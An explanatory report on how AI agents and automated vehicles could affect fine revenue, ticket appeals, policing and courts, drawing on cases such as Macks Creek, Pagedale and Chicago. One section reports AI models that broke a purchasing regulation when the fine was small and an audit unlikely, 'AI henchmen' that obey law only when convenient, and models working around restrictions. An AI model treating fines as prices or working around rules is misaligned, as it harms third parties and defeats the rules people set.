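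Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused these surges, some of which began before ChatGPT existed. In almost all cases, people seem to have used a chatbot to write the text and submitted it themselves. Agents that handle the whole process don't yet appear in the data.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts and found that the share filed by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent afterwards. The share had hardly changed in the years before. Among freely written complaints in two large categories of case, those that looked AI-written cited more legal sources, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. People who rely on AI may have weaker cases, so this doesn't prove that AI made their complaints worse.

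If ticket appeals followed the same pattern, governments would face many more hearings without losing a much larger share of them. In 2023 vehicle owners in New York City contested about 3 percent of speed-camera tickets and won 14 percent of the hearings. If agents raised the contested share to 30 percent, the city would have about 1.6 million extra hearings a year. If owners still won 14 percent, it would lose about $11 million in fines, and at an invented cost of $20 a hearing, the extra hearings would cost $32 million. The tickets were worth about $296 million in all, so the programme would still bring in more than the hearings cost. At more than $43 a hearing, though, the city would lose money on the average contested ticket.

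Small towns beside highways might have more to lose, because drivers from far away are less likely to return to contest a ticket. An agent that could file an appeal from another state would change that, at least where the driver didn't have to attend in person. Each appeal could also take an officer off the road for a hearing.

Some of the extra appeals would deserve to succeed, since cameras sometimes issue tickets by mistake. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most surges, but warn that the quickest methods, such as filing fees, can also shut out people with a good case.

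### Would agents obey the rules or pay the fines?

An agent might also break a rule for its user because the fine costs less than compliance. Suppose a delivery firm's agent chooses where a van stops. A garage costs $10, while stopping illegally at the kerb carries a one-in-20 chance of a $100 fine. The expected fine is $5, so an agent that only minimised costs would choose the kerb. Waymo's parking fines, at roughly 10 cents a trip, are small enough to create a similar incentive.

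*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would help the user. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only if breaking it would do their user more harm than good. The contrast comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what might happen to him.

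O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is mainly about high-stakes work, especially in government, and core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They think requiring agents to obey every law could be too burdensome, and they treat jaywalking as far less important than murder. Most fine revenue comes from violations much closer to jaywalking, so an agent could meet a version of their standard and still park illegally. It could also contest every ticket, because appeals are legal.

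*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes a simpler rule, that an agent should be loyal to its user except when an action would violate the law. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), it is an open question whether researchers can design agents that treat the law as a duty instead of a list of possible costs. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without seeking a consensus.

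*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) directly tested whether AI models treat a fine as a price. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down, and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. A state regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400.

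When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, eleven models complied in all or nearly all of their trials. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for its Gemma 4. It fell by 4 to 21 percentage points for five other models. The remaining five stayed at 100 percent, although the study's introduction describes the drop as affecting every model. Each result comes from at most 25 trials, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

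Okamoto and colleagues compare this result to a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents then came late. Simple deterrence can't explain the AI result, since a small fine should deter at least slightly more than no fine. When the prompt described a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini's compliance returned to 100 percent.

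The wording of the rule mattered too. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast always complied when the rule was worded as a command, whatever the fine. When the prompt only stated that the regulation existed, Grok complied 60 percent of the time, and this fell to 8 percent when the prompt also mentioned the small fine. Under the same conditions, telling models that the purchase was urgent reduced compliance to 9 percent or less in all twelve. Also telling them to follow all laws regardless of what the user wanted fully restored compliance in only one, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

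Ten of the twelve models can be downloaded by anyone, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. More capable models may do better, at least when obeying the rules is also profitable. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models run a simulated online shop that faced large fines if it sold in a market without the right approvals. Compliance violations were one of the failings that separated the weaker models from the successful ones. This suggests better agents may miss fewer deadlines and forms, but it doesn't show what they would do when a fine is cheaper than obeying, which the toner experiment tested. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its own models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

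No comparable experiment seems to have used parking or traffic rules. If agents treated those fines as prices, revenue would probably become more sensitive to the size of the fine. Human drivers in Queensland hardly changed their behaviour when only the fine rose, but an agent could look up the fine and estimate the chance of a ticket. If the city in the delivery example raised its fine from $100 to $250, the expected fine would rise from $5 to $12.50, and every cost-minimising agent with a $10 garage nearby would immediately switch from the kerb to the garage. The city would collect less from those vans than it had at $100.

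## When fine revenue falls, do governments create new rules and charges?

If every delivery van moved to a garage, the city that used to fine them could try to make up the lost revenue by enforcing its other rules more strictly, raising its penalties, banning stops on more streets, or introducing charges or taxes that people owe without breaking any rule. It could also spend less.

Some American governments clearly enforce harder or raise court fees when they are short of money. It is less clear whether they create new offences in response to people obeying the old rules, mainly because obedience has rarely caused the loss of revenue. Most documented losses followed a recession or a new state law.

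### Signs of a revenue motive

Almost any rule with a fine raises some money, so the revenue alone doesn't show why a government adopted it. A revenue motive is more likely if the change follows a budget loss while the danger stays the same, and if only governments that keep the fine money make the change. Mughan and Singla found both patterns in Indiana, where police wrote more tickets after property tax losses, but only in cities with their own court. Their study is still the best evidence that governments enforce rules harder after losing revenue.

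Officials sometimes put the revenue motive in writing. In April 2014 the mayor of Edmundson, near St. Louis, reminded the town's police in a letter that ticket revenue partly funded their department and would affect their pay. The letter appears in Scott's *From Macks Creek to Ferguson*, a law journal article on Missouri's limits on fines.

The details of a rule can also reveal whether a government wants drivers to obey it or wants their money. Signs and warnings help drivers obey, while a rule that is hard to follow brings in more fines. In the 1950s about a million motorists a year passed through Ludowici, Georgia, on the main route between the Northeast and Florida. Somebody rigged the town's traffic light to turn from green straight to red, reportedly with a switch in a barber shop, and a police officer waited at the intersection to ticket drivers who "ran" it. Local residents took a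 shortcut around the light, according to the Reason Foundation. Removing the yellow makes crashes more likely, so safety can't explain the change.

A state engineer watched police in Bel-Ridge, Missouri, switch a crosswalk signal from flashing yellow to red and write $52 tickets, according to a 2000 editorial in the Southeast Missourian.

### Macks Creek turns to parking tickets

Macks Creek, Missouri, had 272 residents and lay on the road to the Lake of the Ozarks resort area. The speed limit dropped from 65 to 45 mph just as drivers came downhill into town. In the mid-1990s, the town's police wrote about 2,900 tickets a year. Fines brought in about $165,000 in 1994, more than three-quarters of the town's revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Ticket-Writing Stops, Speed Trap Goes Broke* (1998). The Reason Foundation puts the share at nearly 75 percent.

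In 1995 Missouri capped the traffic-ticket revenue a town could keep at 45 percent of its total revenue. Police in the town of Macks Creek had stopped the law's sponsor, a state representative, because his tyres touched the white line at the edge of the road. With a budget of about $220,000, Macks Creek could have kept $99,000 in fines under the cap and would have lost $66,000 a year, or 30 percent of its revenue.

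Macks Creek then tried to get around the cap by writing parking citations instead of speeding tickets, according to a 1996 state audit cited by the Reason Foundation. The town's downtown was one block long, so a sudden parking problem is unlikely to explain the change.

The parking tickets didn't save Macks Creek's finances. In February 1997 much of the city government resigned after a public hearing on an audit that found the town owed the state $46,300 and had poor financial controls, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Grant to the Macks Creek, Missouri Police Department* (1998). The town laid off its police, went bankrupt in 1998 with debts of about $160,000, and ceased to exist as a city in 2012.

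How much the cap contributed to the bankruptcy is uncertain. Scott calls the two "apparently unrelated". But the town's debts were less than two and a half times the estimated annual loss, and the town, which had relied on fines, had little to tax. Bad management made things worse. Federal auditors questioned $15,826 of the $25,788 that Macks Creek had received in grants to hire more police.

### Curtains and hedges in Pagedale

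For nearly two decades, Missouri's cap left out some fines. A city could keep a fine outside the cap by changing a moving violation to a non-moving one, until legislators closed that loophole in 2013. They lowered the cap to 35 percent in 2009 and 30 percent in 2013, but fines for breaking housing and property codes still didn't count towards it.

Relabelling has also happened in Georgia, where the state presumes that a police department is misusing its radar if speeding fines reach 35 percent of the police budget, not counting fines for the fastest drivers. State investigators found that the city of Lenox had "consistently altered" lesser speeding violations into other offences, which kept the fines out of the calculation. Lenox has fewer than 800 residents and collected $1.3 million in fines and forfeitures in 2022, which was 73 percent of its budget.

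Pagedale, a suburb of St. Louis with about 3,000 residents, became the best-known example of a city fining people for the condition of their homes. The Institute for Justice, which sued Pagedale in 2015 on behalf of residents, reported that the city's non-traffic tickets had risen 495 percent since 2010. The city wrote 2,255 of them in 2014, about two per household. If that increase runs through 2014, the city wrote about 380 in 2010.

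Pagedale's code banned hedges over three feet high, basketball hoops in front of houses and windows without screens. The city also prosecuted residents for things the code didn't forbid, such as a crack in a driveway. It eventually cited 39 percent of its adults for housing violations, according to the Institute for Justice's *A Historic Victory Against Taxation by Citation* (2018). It issued 32,229 tickets of all kinds between January 2010 and October 2016.

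Pagedale's own accounts cast doubt on the residents' lawyers' claim that the cap on traffic fines caused the increase. In 2013 the city collected $356,601 in fines and fees of every kind. This was 17.7 percent of its revenue, well below the 30 percent the state allowed, so the cap wasn't forcing Pagedale to give up traffic fines that year. In 2015 legislators lowered the cap for St. Louis County to 12.5 percent, which would have affected the city, but most of the increase came earlier.

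A fall in traffic revenue is a better explanation. The newspaper investigation that produced the ticket counts linked them to declining traffic revenue. Pagedale budgeted for $353,000 in fines and fees in 2014–15, roughly what it had collected in 2013, so the city seems to have been trying to keep its income steady. The court cost only $90,758 to run in 2013, so it made a profit.

Residents sued to stop the practice, and a settlement that a federal judge approved in 2018 required Pagedale to repeal the rules against harmless conditions and stop ticketing people for things not in its code. By then Missouri had extended its cap to fines for ordinance violations.

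St. Louis County as a whole shows much less sign of substitution. In the first seven months of 2015, traffic cases in its 81 municipal courts fell 39 percent from a year earlier, and the money the courts collected fell 38 percent, the Associated Press (2015) reported. If cities had replaced traffic tickets with other fines, the money should have fallen by less than the cases. But scrutiny was intense that year after the Ferguson protests, so officials may have avoided practices they would otherwise have tried.

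Twelve of the county's towns sued the state to keep more of their fine revenue, including one that got 55 percent of its budget from its court, according to Reason's *Fighting for Fines* (2016). Ferguson officials had treated the earlier cap as a target and discussed balancing camera and traffic fines so that the total came "as close as possible to the statutory limit of 30%".

### Chicago tickets slower drivers

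In March 2021 Chicago's speed cameras began ticketing drivers who were only 6 mph over the limit. For drivers, this had much the same effect as a lower speed limit, although it wasn't a new offence because driving that fast was already illegal. The cameras recorded just over 27,000 violations in February 2021 and more than 326,000 in March, according to WBEZ's *Would lowering the citywide speed limit actually slow down Chicago drivers?* (2024). Thirteen extra cameras account for only a small part of the increase.

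Most of the money came from drivers going 6 to 10 mph over the limit, who got $35 tickets. Tickets for going at least 11 mph over were worth $63.5 million between March 2021 and early April 2023, according to 94.7 WLS. That is about a third of the $185.2 million that ABC7 Chicago reported for roughly the same two years. Nearly all the rest would have come from the $35 tickets.

According to Nitkin's *Lightfoot, budget officials defend expanding speeding tickets*, the change was part of Mayor Lori Lightfoot's plan to close a $1.2 billion budget gap, partly by raising an extra $38.8 million from fines, fees and forfeitures. Lightfoot had campaigned partly on ending the city's reliance on tickets to balance its budget. City officials said the main purpose was safety, and their proposal did include a warning for the first offence, which a government interested only in money would have left out.

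The city had little direct evidence that the lower threshold improved safety. It cited a University of Illinois study that found 15 percent fewer serious crashes after cameras went up, but the study covered years before the change. ProPublica reported in 2022 that nobody had analysed the lower threshold in depth, although the city said that average speeds past the cameras had dropped by about 1 mph. Safety may well have been a real aim of the change, but the budget seems to explain its timing.

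Chicago comes closest to a real case of a government losing money because people obeyed. By the third year of the lower ticketing threshold, violations had fallen by at least 25 percent at most of the cameras WBEZ studied. The cameras issued $28 million less in fines in the first nine months of 2024 than a year earlier, according to Illinois Policy. City leaders were then considering more cameras and a cut in the default speed limit from 30 to 25 mph. WBEZ noted that the lower limit would raise the fine for driving at 36 mph from $35 to $100 under the existing fine schedule.

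Chicago added 50 speed cameras under Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against them but faced a budget gap of nearly $1 billion. He openly presented the new cameras as a way to raise money, and even Streetsblog Chicago (2025), which supports the cameras, accepted that description.

The city had projected that revenue would rise by $11.4 million with the new cameras. It rose by only $4.6 million in 2025, to $64.2 million, although the number of tickets rose by nearly 26 percent, according to Rossi (2026), in *Chicago speed cameras ticket drivers every 48 seconds*. Cameras that started partway through the year may explain some of the shortfall. Rossi's 2024 total of $59.6 million is also far below the $90.9 million that Illinois Policy had published earlier for that year, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the amounts.

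According to *Taxpayers fund expanded bike, bus lane enforcement* (Talamonti, 2026), Chicago is extending its camera system to bus and bike lanes. Blocking a bus lane delays everybody on the bus, so the city would have a reason to do this even if the fines raised no money.

### Higher fines and court fees

Raising a fine is simpler than finding new offenders. In 2025 Maryland replaced its flat $40 speed-camera fine with fines of $40 to $425, depending on how far the driver exceeded the limit.

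Maryland's scale of speed-camera fines is weak evidence of a revenue motive. It leaves the lowest fine at $40, and most camera tickets tend to go to drivers near the bottom of the scale. In Chicago, 81 percent of speed-camera tickets in 2025 were for going 6 to 10 mph over the limit. A state that wanted as much money as possible would have raised the $40 fine. Maryland's scale is closer to what Polinsky and Shavell recommend, with higher fines for more harmful driving, although it will still raise more per ticket on average unless the fastest drivers slow down. The state's decision to allow speed cameras statewide in 2009 looks more like an attempt to raise money, because it had a large budget deficit at the time.

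Ferguson provides direct evidence that officials wanted higher fines for the money. The court clerk complained to the judge and the police chief that a new prosecutor wasn't recommending high enough fines. In one case, involving a derelict vehicle and a failure to comply, the fines came to $76 instead of the usual $400.

A 2014 survey by National Public Radio found that 48 states had raised their civil or criminal court fees since 2010, following the Great Recession. The timing is consistent with states looking for revenue. But because nearly every state raised fees, there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without a recession. Some of the increases may only have kept up with inflation, and the increases in civil fees were user charges, not enforcement revenue.

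States may soon raise fines and fees again. A 2025 federal budget law shifted some health care and food aid costs to them, and Boddupalli argues in *Increasing Fines Or Fees Is Unlikely To Save State And Local Budgets* that fines may look politically easier than taxes. But higher fees may not bring in much. About one in four American adults who were charged fines or fees in 2024 still owed money from that year or earlier.

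### Taxes, charges and smaller budgets

Mantua, Utah, reduced its dependence on fines without collecting much less. In 2014 the town of fewer than 1,300 people raised about $220,000 from traffic fines, over a third of its $649,000 in revenue. In April 2021, when the town was short of money, its mayor told residents they could have more traffic enforcement or higher taxes. In 2024 fines raised $206,800, which was 13 percent of the general fund and implies a fund of about $1.6 million. The two percentages use different measures of revenue, but Mantua's other income must have grown a great deal.

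State law can make it difficult to replace lost fines with taxes. Missouri requires a public vote before a city raises taxes, but not before it collects more in fines, as nextSTL's *As Wealth and Residents Flee, St. Louis County Munis Turn to Fines* points out. A council that expects to lose the vote can use inspections to collect more fines instead. Cities may therefore replace lost fines with whatever they can adopt without asking voters, rather than the fairest option or the one that raises the most money.

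Other towns have cut spending instead. Macks Creek closed its police department, and St. Ann, another suburb of St. Louis, laid off officers after Missouri tightened its cap. Property taxes can also cover small losses, as they could in Niagara-on-the-Lake, Ontario, after the province banned speed cameras.

None of the evidence shows a government introducing a new user charge because its fine revenue fell. This doesn't rule it out, since no large city has yet lost most of its fine revenue to better behaviour.

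### If machines obeyed every rule

If automated vehicles obeyed every traffic and parking rule, a new prohibition would raise no money from them, however high the fine. To replace the lost revenue, a city would have to collect more from the remaining human drivers or charge automated vehicles for lawful activity. Each step of this argument has exceptions.

A company whose self-driving vehicles are programmed to obey traffic rules can still be fined if their maps are out of date. If a city bans stopping on a street where a fleet makes 300 stops a day, and cameras catch every stop, a $100 fine brings in $30,000 a day until the company updates its map. If the update takes a week, the city collects $210,000 and then nothing more. Human drivers also get more tickets when enforcement is new. Three of the seven Chicago cameras with the most violations in 2023 were installed that year. But drivers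 adjust gradually, whereas one update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet. To keep collecting fines from the fleet, the city would have to keep changing its rules, which would be hard to defend as safety policy.

Vague rules could bring in money for longer than precise ones. Pagedale required curtains to be "neatly hung, in a presentable appearance", which let an inspector decide who had broken the rule. Some traffic offences also depend on an officer's judgement, such as driving too fast for the weather, and no software can guarantee that an officer will judge a car to have complied.

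Some traffic rules are impossible to obey, even for a driverless car. One approaching Ludowici's traffic light at the speed limit would have run the red, as human drivers did, because the light changed without a yellow. Driverless fleets would probably make this kind of trap harder to run, because their cameras would record the missing yellow and a company whose cars kept getting tickets at the same light would soon notice. Even without such recordings, Georgia eventually invalidated 1,553 of Ludowici's citations because of errors and procedural violations.

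If machines made up a share *m* of all drivers, each remaining human driver would have to pay 1/(1 − *m*) times as much to keep revenue the same. The table applies this to the imaginary town with 100,000 drivers, where fines can raise at most $5 million a year. It assumes the town already charges the fine that raises the most money, so any extra revenue has to come from new offences.

| Drivers replaced | Most the old rules can raise | Needed from new offences | New fines per human driver | Total fines per human driver |
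| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $5 million | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| 20% | $4 million | $1 million | $12.50 | $62.50 |
| 40% | $3 million | $2 million | $33 | $83 |
| 60% | $2 million | $3 million | $75 | $125 |
| 80% | $1 million | $4 million | $200 | $250 |

Early on, the town could make up its loss with a modest new fine, which might attract little attention. Once machines had replaced 80 percent of drivers, each remaining human driver would have to pay five times as much as before to keep revenue level. The town would probably fall short long before then, because many people would stop driving, refuse to pay, or obey the new rules too.

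Voters could also object, but Chicago's experience suggests that this is weak protection. Its council voted 26 to 18 in July 2022 to keep the lower speed-camera threshold, and the next mayor campaigned as a critic of the cameras but installed more after taking office.

A government could instead turn to offences that have nothing to do with driving, as Pagedale did. That would be much harder for a small highway town, because most of the people it fines don't live there. Pagedale's fines and fees came to about $119 per resident in 2013. Henderson, Louisiana, collects $847 per resident, so it would need to fine its residents about seven times as heavily as Pagedale did to replace what it gets from passing drivers.

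Charges on lawful use avoid these problems, because operators still pay them when their vehicles obey every rule. San Francisco's parking fines cost Waymo roughly 10 cents a trip. A 10-cent charge for each trip would raise the same amount even if the cars never stopped illegally, and a $1 charge would raise about ten times as much if the number of trips didn't fall. Either charge would be cheap to collect, since a single company would pay it and already records every trip. The city could also base the charge on how much kerb space or road each trip uses, which would give it a purpose beyond revenue.

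Cities may lack the power to impose such charges or write new rules for driverless cars. Texas has barred its cities since 2017 from regulating how automated vehicles operate, although Austin can still ticket a Waymo for parking illegally. Where the state has taken this power, any new charge depends on state legislators, who may want the money for the state.

A fleet owner can also resist in ways that ordinary drivers can't. A driver with a $115 parking ticket has little reason to hire a lawyer, and Pagedale's residents needed an outside law firm to take up their case. A company that faces the same fine thousands of times can afford to challenge the rule in court or lobby the state to overturn it. It would have as much reason to fight a charge as a fine, unless it got something in return, such as kerb space where its cars could stop legally.

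## What would happen to police, courts and the drivers who remain?

The law professor Elizabeth Joh writes in *Automated Seizures* that a traffic stop is the most common contact American adults have with the police. If automated vehicles made most stops unnecessary, officers would have more time to investigate crimes, but some towns could no longer afford the officers. Police would also lose a legal reason to stop cars they find suspicious. The people still driving, who may be poorer on average, could face a larger share of the remaining enforcement.

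### Would police solve more crimes?

The main evidence comes from *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (2018). Goldstein, Sances and You compared the finances of 5,935 American cities and towns in 2007 and 2012 with their clearance rates, the share of crimes for which police charge or otherwise identify a culprit. They measured dependence on fines, fees and forfeitures as a share of own-source revenue, the money a city raises itself. That share averaged 2 percent.

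Small towns that relied more on fines solved a smaller share of violent crimes than other small towns in the same county. In places with up to 28,010 residents, each extra percentage point of revenue from fines was associated with a violent crime clearance rate 0.23 percentage points lower, after adjusting for crime, police budgets, income and other differences. A town that got 12 percent of its revenue from fines would therefore have a clearance rate about 2 points lower than a similar town that got 2 percent. There was no such pattern for property crime.

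This comparison can't establish which came first. Unsolved crime could keep people from moving to a town, which would lower property values and leave the town more dependent on fines. Goldstein and colleagues therefore used average commuting time as an instrument, meaning something that affects fine revenue but has no other connection to clearance rates. People who drive for longer give police more chances to stop them, so towns with long commutes collect more in fines. If those towns also solve fewer crimes, and nothing else about long commutes explains it, the fines are responsible.

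By this method, each extra percentage point of revenue from fines cut small towns' clearance rate for violent crime by 4.8 points, about 20 times the first estimate. The clearance rate for property crime fell by 7.9 points. These effects are too large to believe, since they imply that ten extra points of revenue from fines would lower a town's clearance rate for violent crime by 48 points.

The likely problem is that commuting time has little effect on fines. Doubling it raises a town's dependence on fines by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the calculation scales up a small difference, along with any other effect of long commutes. For example, a town whose residents are away all day may have fewer witnesses. Goldstein and colleagues did check that earlier crime and clearance rates were unrelated to commuting times. In an earlier draft, they used oil and gas booms as the instrument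 and got 3.7 points, but a boom can also change a town in many ways. The estimate of 0.23 points is the safer guide.

Goldstein and colleagues attribute the effect to small towns, where the same officers write tickets and investigate assaults. Small departments in the study averaged 20 officers, while larger ones averaged 248 and had more specialists. However, the same-county estimate for larger cities was almost identical, at 0.20 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

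The study has no data on how officers spend their time, and distrust could also explain the results, since people who resent heavy ticketing may be less willing to help detectives. If ticketing lowers clearance rates by taking up officers' time, the rates could improve as soon as officers stopped writing tickets, whereas trust would probably take longer to recover.

Studies of asset forfeiture differ on how strongly financial incentives affect policing. Kelly and Kole (2016), in *The Effects of Asset Forfeiture on Policing*, found some statistical evidence that agencies change their policing in response to forfeiture, but judged the effects economically "very weak". Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski (2021), in *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives*, found a much larger response, estimating that drug arrests rose by about 37 percent in the years after a 1984 federal law let local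 police share the proceeds of forfeited property. Road deaths also rose, apparently because police enforced traffic laws less.

Police agencies often keep forfeiture proceeds themselves, whereas ticket money usually goes to the city, so forfeiture should influence police work more than tickets do. Losing ticket revenue might change that work very little if Kelly and Kole are right, but if Kantor and colleagues are right, officers may shift to other work that brings in money, such as drug arrests, rather than to solving assaults. More drug arrests wouldn't necessarily make people safer. *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue*, Kelly's study for the Institute for Justice, found that forfeiture has no meaningful effect on crime.

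### Towns that lost their ticket money

Poulan, Georgia, is an encouraging example. Its fine revenue fell 45 percent after the state raised the speed limit on its main road. The police chief, Larry Whisenant, told a newspaper that he used to think of himself as "the traffic guy" but had learned to do more community policing. According to the Reason Foundation, he acknowledged that this hadn't happened while traffic enforcement was more lucrative.

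It's unclear whether Poulan's police then solved more crimes. The town could afford to keep them because it still collected plenty in fines, which even in fiscal 2023 exceeded the $396,884 it spent on public safety. The town's general fund also covered $57,532 in bills for its loss-making water system. If the fines disappeared, Poulan could have trouble paying for water as well as police.

St. Ann, Missouri, a St. Louis suburb of fewer than 13,000 people, cut its police force instead. After a shopping mall's closure cost the city millions in sales tax, it came to rely on tickets from a short stretch of highway. When Missouri tightened its cap on fine revenue in 2015, police chief Aaron Jimenez expected to lose $1.5 million and laid off ten officers before the new limit took effect. Half of them were able to retire, according to Reason's *Missouri Law Puts a Cap on Municipal Piracy*. Charlack,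 another small town nearby, dissolved its force and hired a local police cooperative, according to Reason's *Traffic Court Piracy*.

Goldstein and colleagues compared towns with similar police budgets, so their results apply to a town that stops relying on fines but keeps its officers. St. Ann lost ten officers, half as many as the average small department in their study employed. A town that makes cuts like these may solve no more crimes than before, even if its remaining officers spend less time on traffic.

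The layoffs weren't necessarily harmful. Some of the officers may have done little except write tickets on the highway, and a cooperative may serve a tiny town better than its own force could. Missouri's cap also differs from automation because it reduced the money from tickets while drivers could go on speeding. Automated vehicles would reduce both the money and the need for traffic police.

### Fewer cases for the courts

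State courts received between 44.9 million and 56.3 million traffic cases a year from 2007 to 2016, according to figures cited in *Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-Escalation* (Woods, 2019). If a quarter of those cases disappeared, courts would receive 11 to 14 million fewer a year.

Most of these would have taken little of a judge's time. In FenderBender's *How Will AVs Impact Traffic Fines and Fees?* (2023), Selika Talbott of the Mineta Transportation Institute says that drivers contest only 5 percent of tickets. At that rate, the courts would lose about 560,000 to 700,000 contested cases.

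The remaining cases could be harder on average. If people who can easily pay are the first to stop driving, courts will lose their simplest cases and keep the ones that need several hearings or end in jail. The income of courts that depend on ticket fees could then fall faster than their workload.

Courts can also reduce this work without any change in how people drive. St. Ann used to earn a significant amount by jailing poor people for other towns. Two civil rights groups sued the city for holding people who couldn't pay a preset bail. The resulting court order required the city to release most people soon after booking, and Jimenez said the jail then had no prisoners for the first time in his 19 years there.

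### Stopping a car to look for something else

Police also use traffic stops to investigate crimes unrelated to driving. In a pretext stop, an officer has a valid traffic reason to stop a car but does so to look for evidence of another crime.

The Supreme Court allowed this in a case that began in Washington, DC, in June 1993. Plainclothes officers in an unmarked car noticed a Pathfinder truck waiting at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds while its driver looked down into the passenger's lap. When the police turned round, the truck turned right without signalling and sped off. They caught up with it at a red light, where an officer walked to the window and saw two large bags of what appeared to be crack cocaine in Michael Whren's hands.

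In *Michael Whren v. United States* (1996), Whren and the driver, who were both Black, argued that traffic law is too detailed for anyone to obey completely, so police can stop almost anybody and might choose whom to stop by race. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that a stop is lawful if police have probable cause to believe the driver broke a traffic rule. The officer's real motive doesn't matter under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Drivers who believe police singled them out by race must rely instead on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

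An automated Pathfinder would have signalled and kept to a lawful speed. The officers would have needed another reason to stop it, and they might never have found the drugs.

Most traffic stops are for offences that automated vehicles should avoid. The table uses data on 2.1 million stops in Connecticut from 2016 to 2019, compiled by Woods (2022) in *Conventional Traffic Policing in the Age of Automated Driving*. The last column is a rough judgement based partly on Woods.

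| Reason for the stop | Stops | Share | Would an automated vehicle avoid it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving violations, such as speeding | 1,405,760 | 66.4% | Mostly |
| Registration and number plates | 263,132 | 12.4% | No, the owner still has to keep these in order |
| Faulty lights and other equipment | 196,406 | 9.3% | No, lights can still fail |
| Seat belts | 69,554 | 3.3% | No, passengers still have to wear them |
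| Driver's licences and administrative offences | 51,695 | 2.4% | Partly, if riders need no licence |
| Tinted windows | 25,729 | 1.2% | Perhaps, if the law changes |
| Other | 105,675 | 5.0% | Unclear |

Up to two-thirds of these stops could disappear, but many pretext stops might not. Woods cites research showing that police use non-moving violations, such as a broken light, as pretexts more often than moving ones. One study of Cincinnati found that Black drivers were twice as likely as white drivers to be stopped this way. An officer could still validly stop a robotaxi for a broken tail light, although a fleet company can probably repair its cars sooner than a driver who is short of money.

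Fewer stops would mean fewer chances for an encounter to turn violent, as Woods argued in 2019. Officers could benefit too. Of the 47 officers who died accidentally on duty in 2017, 35 died in vehicle crashes and six were hit by vehicles while on foot.

Some police leaders worry that with fewer traffic stops they would detect fewer crimes and catch fewer suspects, and they argue that visible stops deter crime. A newspaper published by an international police chiefs' association called traffic stops "our most effective tool for interdicting criminals". It's unclear how much evidence police would lose, and any estimate would have to count the stops that find nothing as well as those that find drugs.

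Police could replace some traffic stops with requests for data. An automated vehicle can record where it has been, which would let police reconstruct a suspect's past trips. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Orin Kerr suggested that police might need a warrant for this, depending on how the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States*, a case about phone location records. In 2018 the Court required a warrant for those records, but it didn't rule on cars. A warrant requirement would protect passengers better than drivers are protected now, because police would need evidence of a crime, while today they can stop a driver for a missed turn signal. But the records would also cover people no officer would have thought to stop.

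Police might also stop cars remotely, a possibility that Joh examines. At a closed meeting of US transport regulators in March 2018, participants were sceptical about letting police disable automated vehicles, because hackers or terrorists could exploit the same feature.

Legislators could also make automated vehicles easier to stop. The legal scholar Tracy Pearl (2022) warns that criminals could use fully automated vehicles with very little risk of detection. Legislators could respond by restricting anything that blocks the view into the car or, more extremely, by treating everyone who uses these cars as having agreed to traffic stops without suspicion. Under the second rule, passengers in a car that had obeyed every traffic law would have less protection from being stopped than drivers have today.

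### Who would still be paying fines?

Woods expects richer and better educated people to buy automated vehicles first, because the cars will be expensive and surveys find these groups the most interested. Poorer people would keep driving older cars, and they would get most of the tickets if governments wrote more to replace the lost revenue. Talbott told FenderBender that people who can't afford an automated vehicle will become "larger targets" for fines.

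Joh made a more cautious prediction, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Mean Cops Won't Have Excuses to Pull People Over*. In the near term, less affluent people would face the same kind of policing as now, while police would search richer people's data.

The effect on the remaining drivers depends largely on whether police cut traffic patrols as the number of drivers falls. If 20 percent of drivers switched to self-driving cars and police made just as many stops, each remaining driver's chance of being stopped would rise by a quarter, even if nobody wanted more revenue. If police made 20 percent fewer stops, the chance would stay the same.

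Poorer drivers could pay a larger share of all fines without paying more. Suppose a town's 100,000 drivers each pay $50 a year in fines, and 20,000 people from the richer half switch to automated vehicles. The poorer half still pays $2.5 million, but its share of the total rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. If the town then recovers the lost $1 million equally from the remaining drivers, the poorer half pays about $3.1 million.

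After budget losses, police in Indiana wrote extra tickets to drivers with higher incomes, who were more likely to pay. Police couldn't keep doing this if most of those drivers switched to self-driving cars.

Woods describes several ways that stops could become more concentrated on poorer people. Police might patrol mainly on roads with many human drivers. In 2020 Michigan announced plans to reserve a lane for self-driving vehicles along a 40-mile route between Detroit and Ann Arbor. Officers on a road like that could focus on the other lanes. An old car might also look more suspicious in a neighbourhood where most people had automated ones. Officers have already testified in court that drug couriers favour older vehicles.

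These arguments mostly assume that people will own automated vehicles. Woods acknowledges that analysts expected the cars to arrive in fleets first, and Waymo's robotaxis are for hire. Passengers need to afford only a fare rather than a car, so the gap between rich and poor could be smaller than Woods expects.

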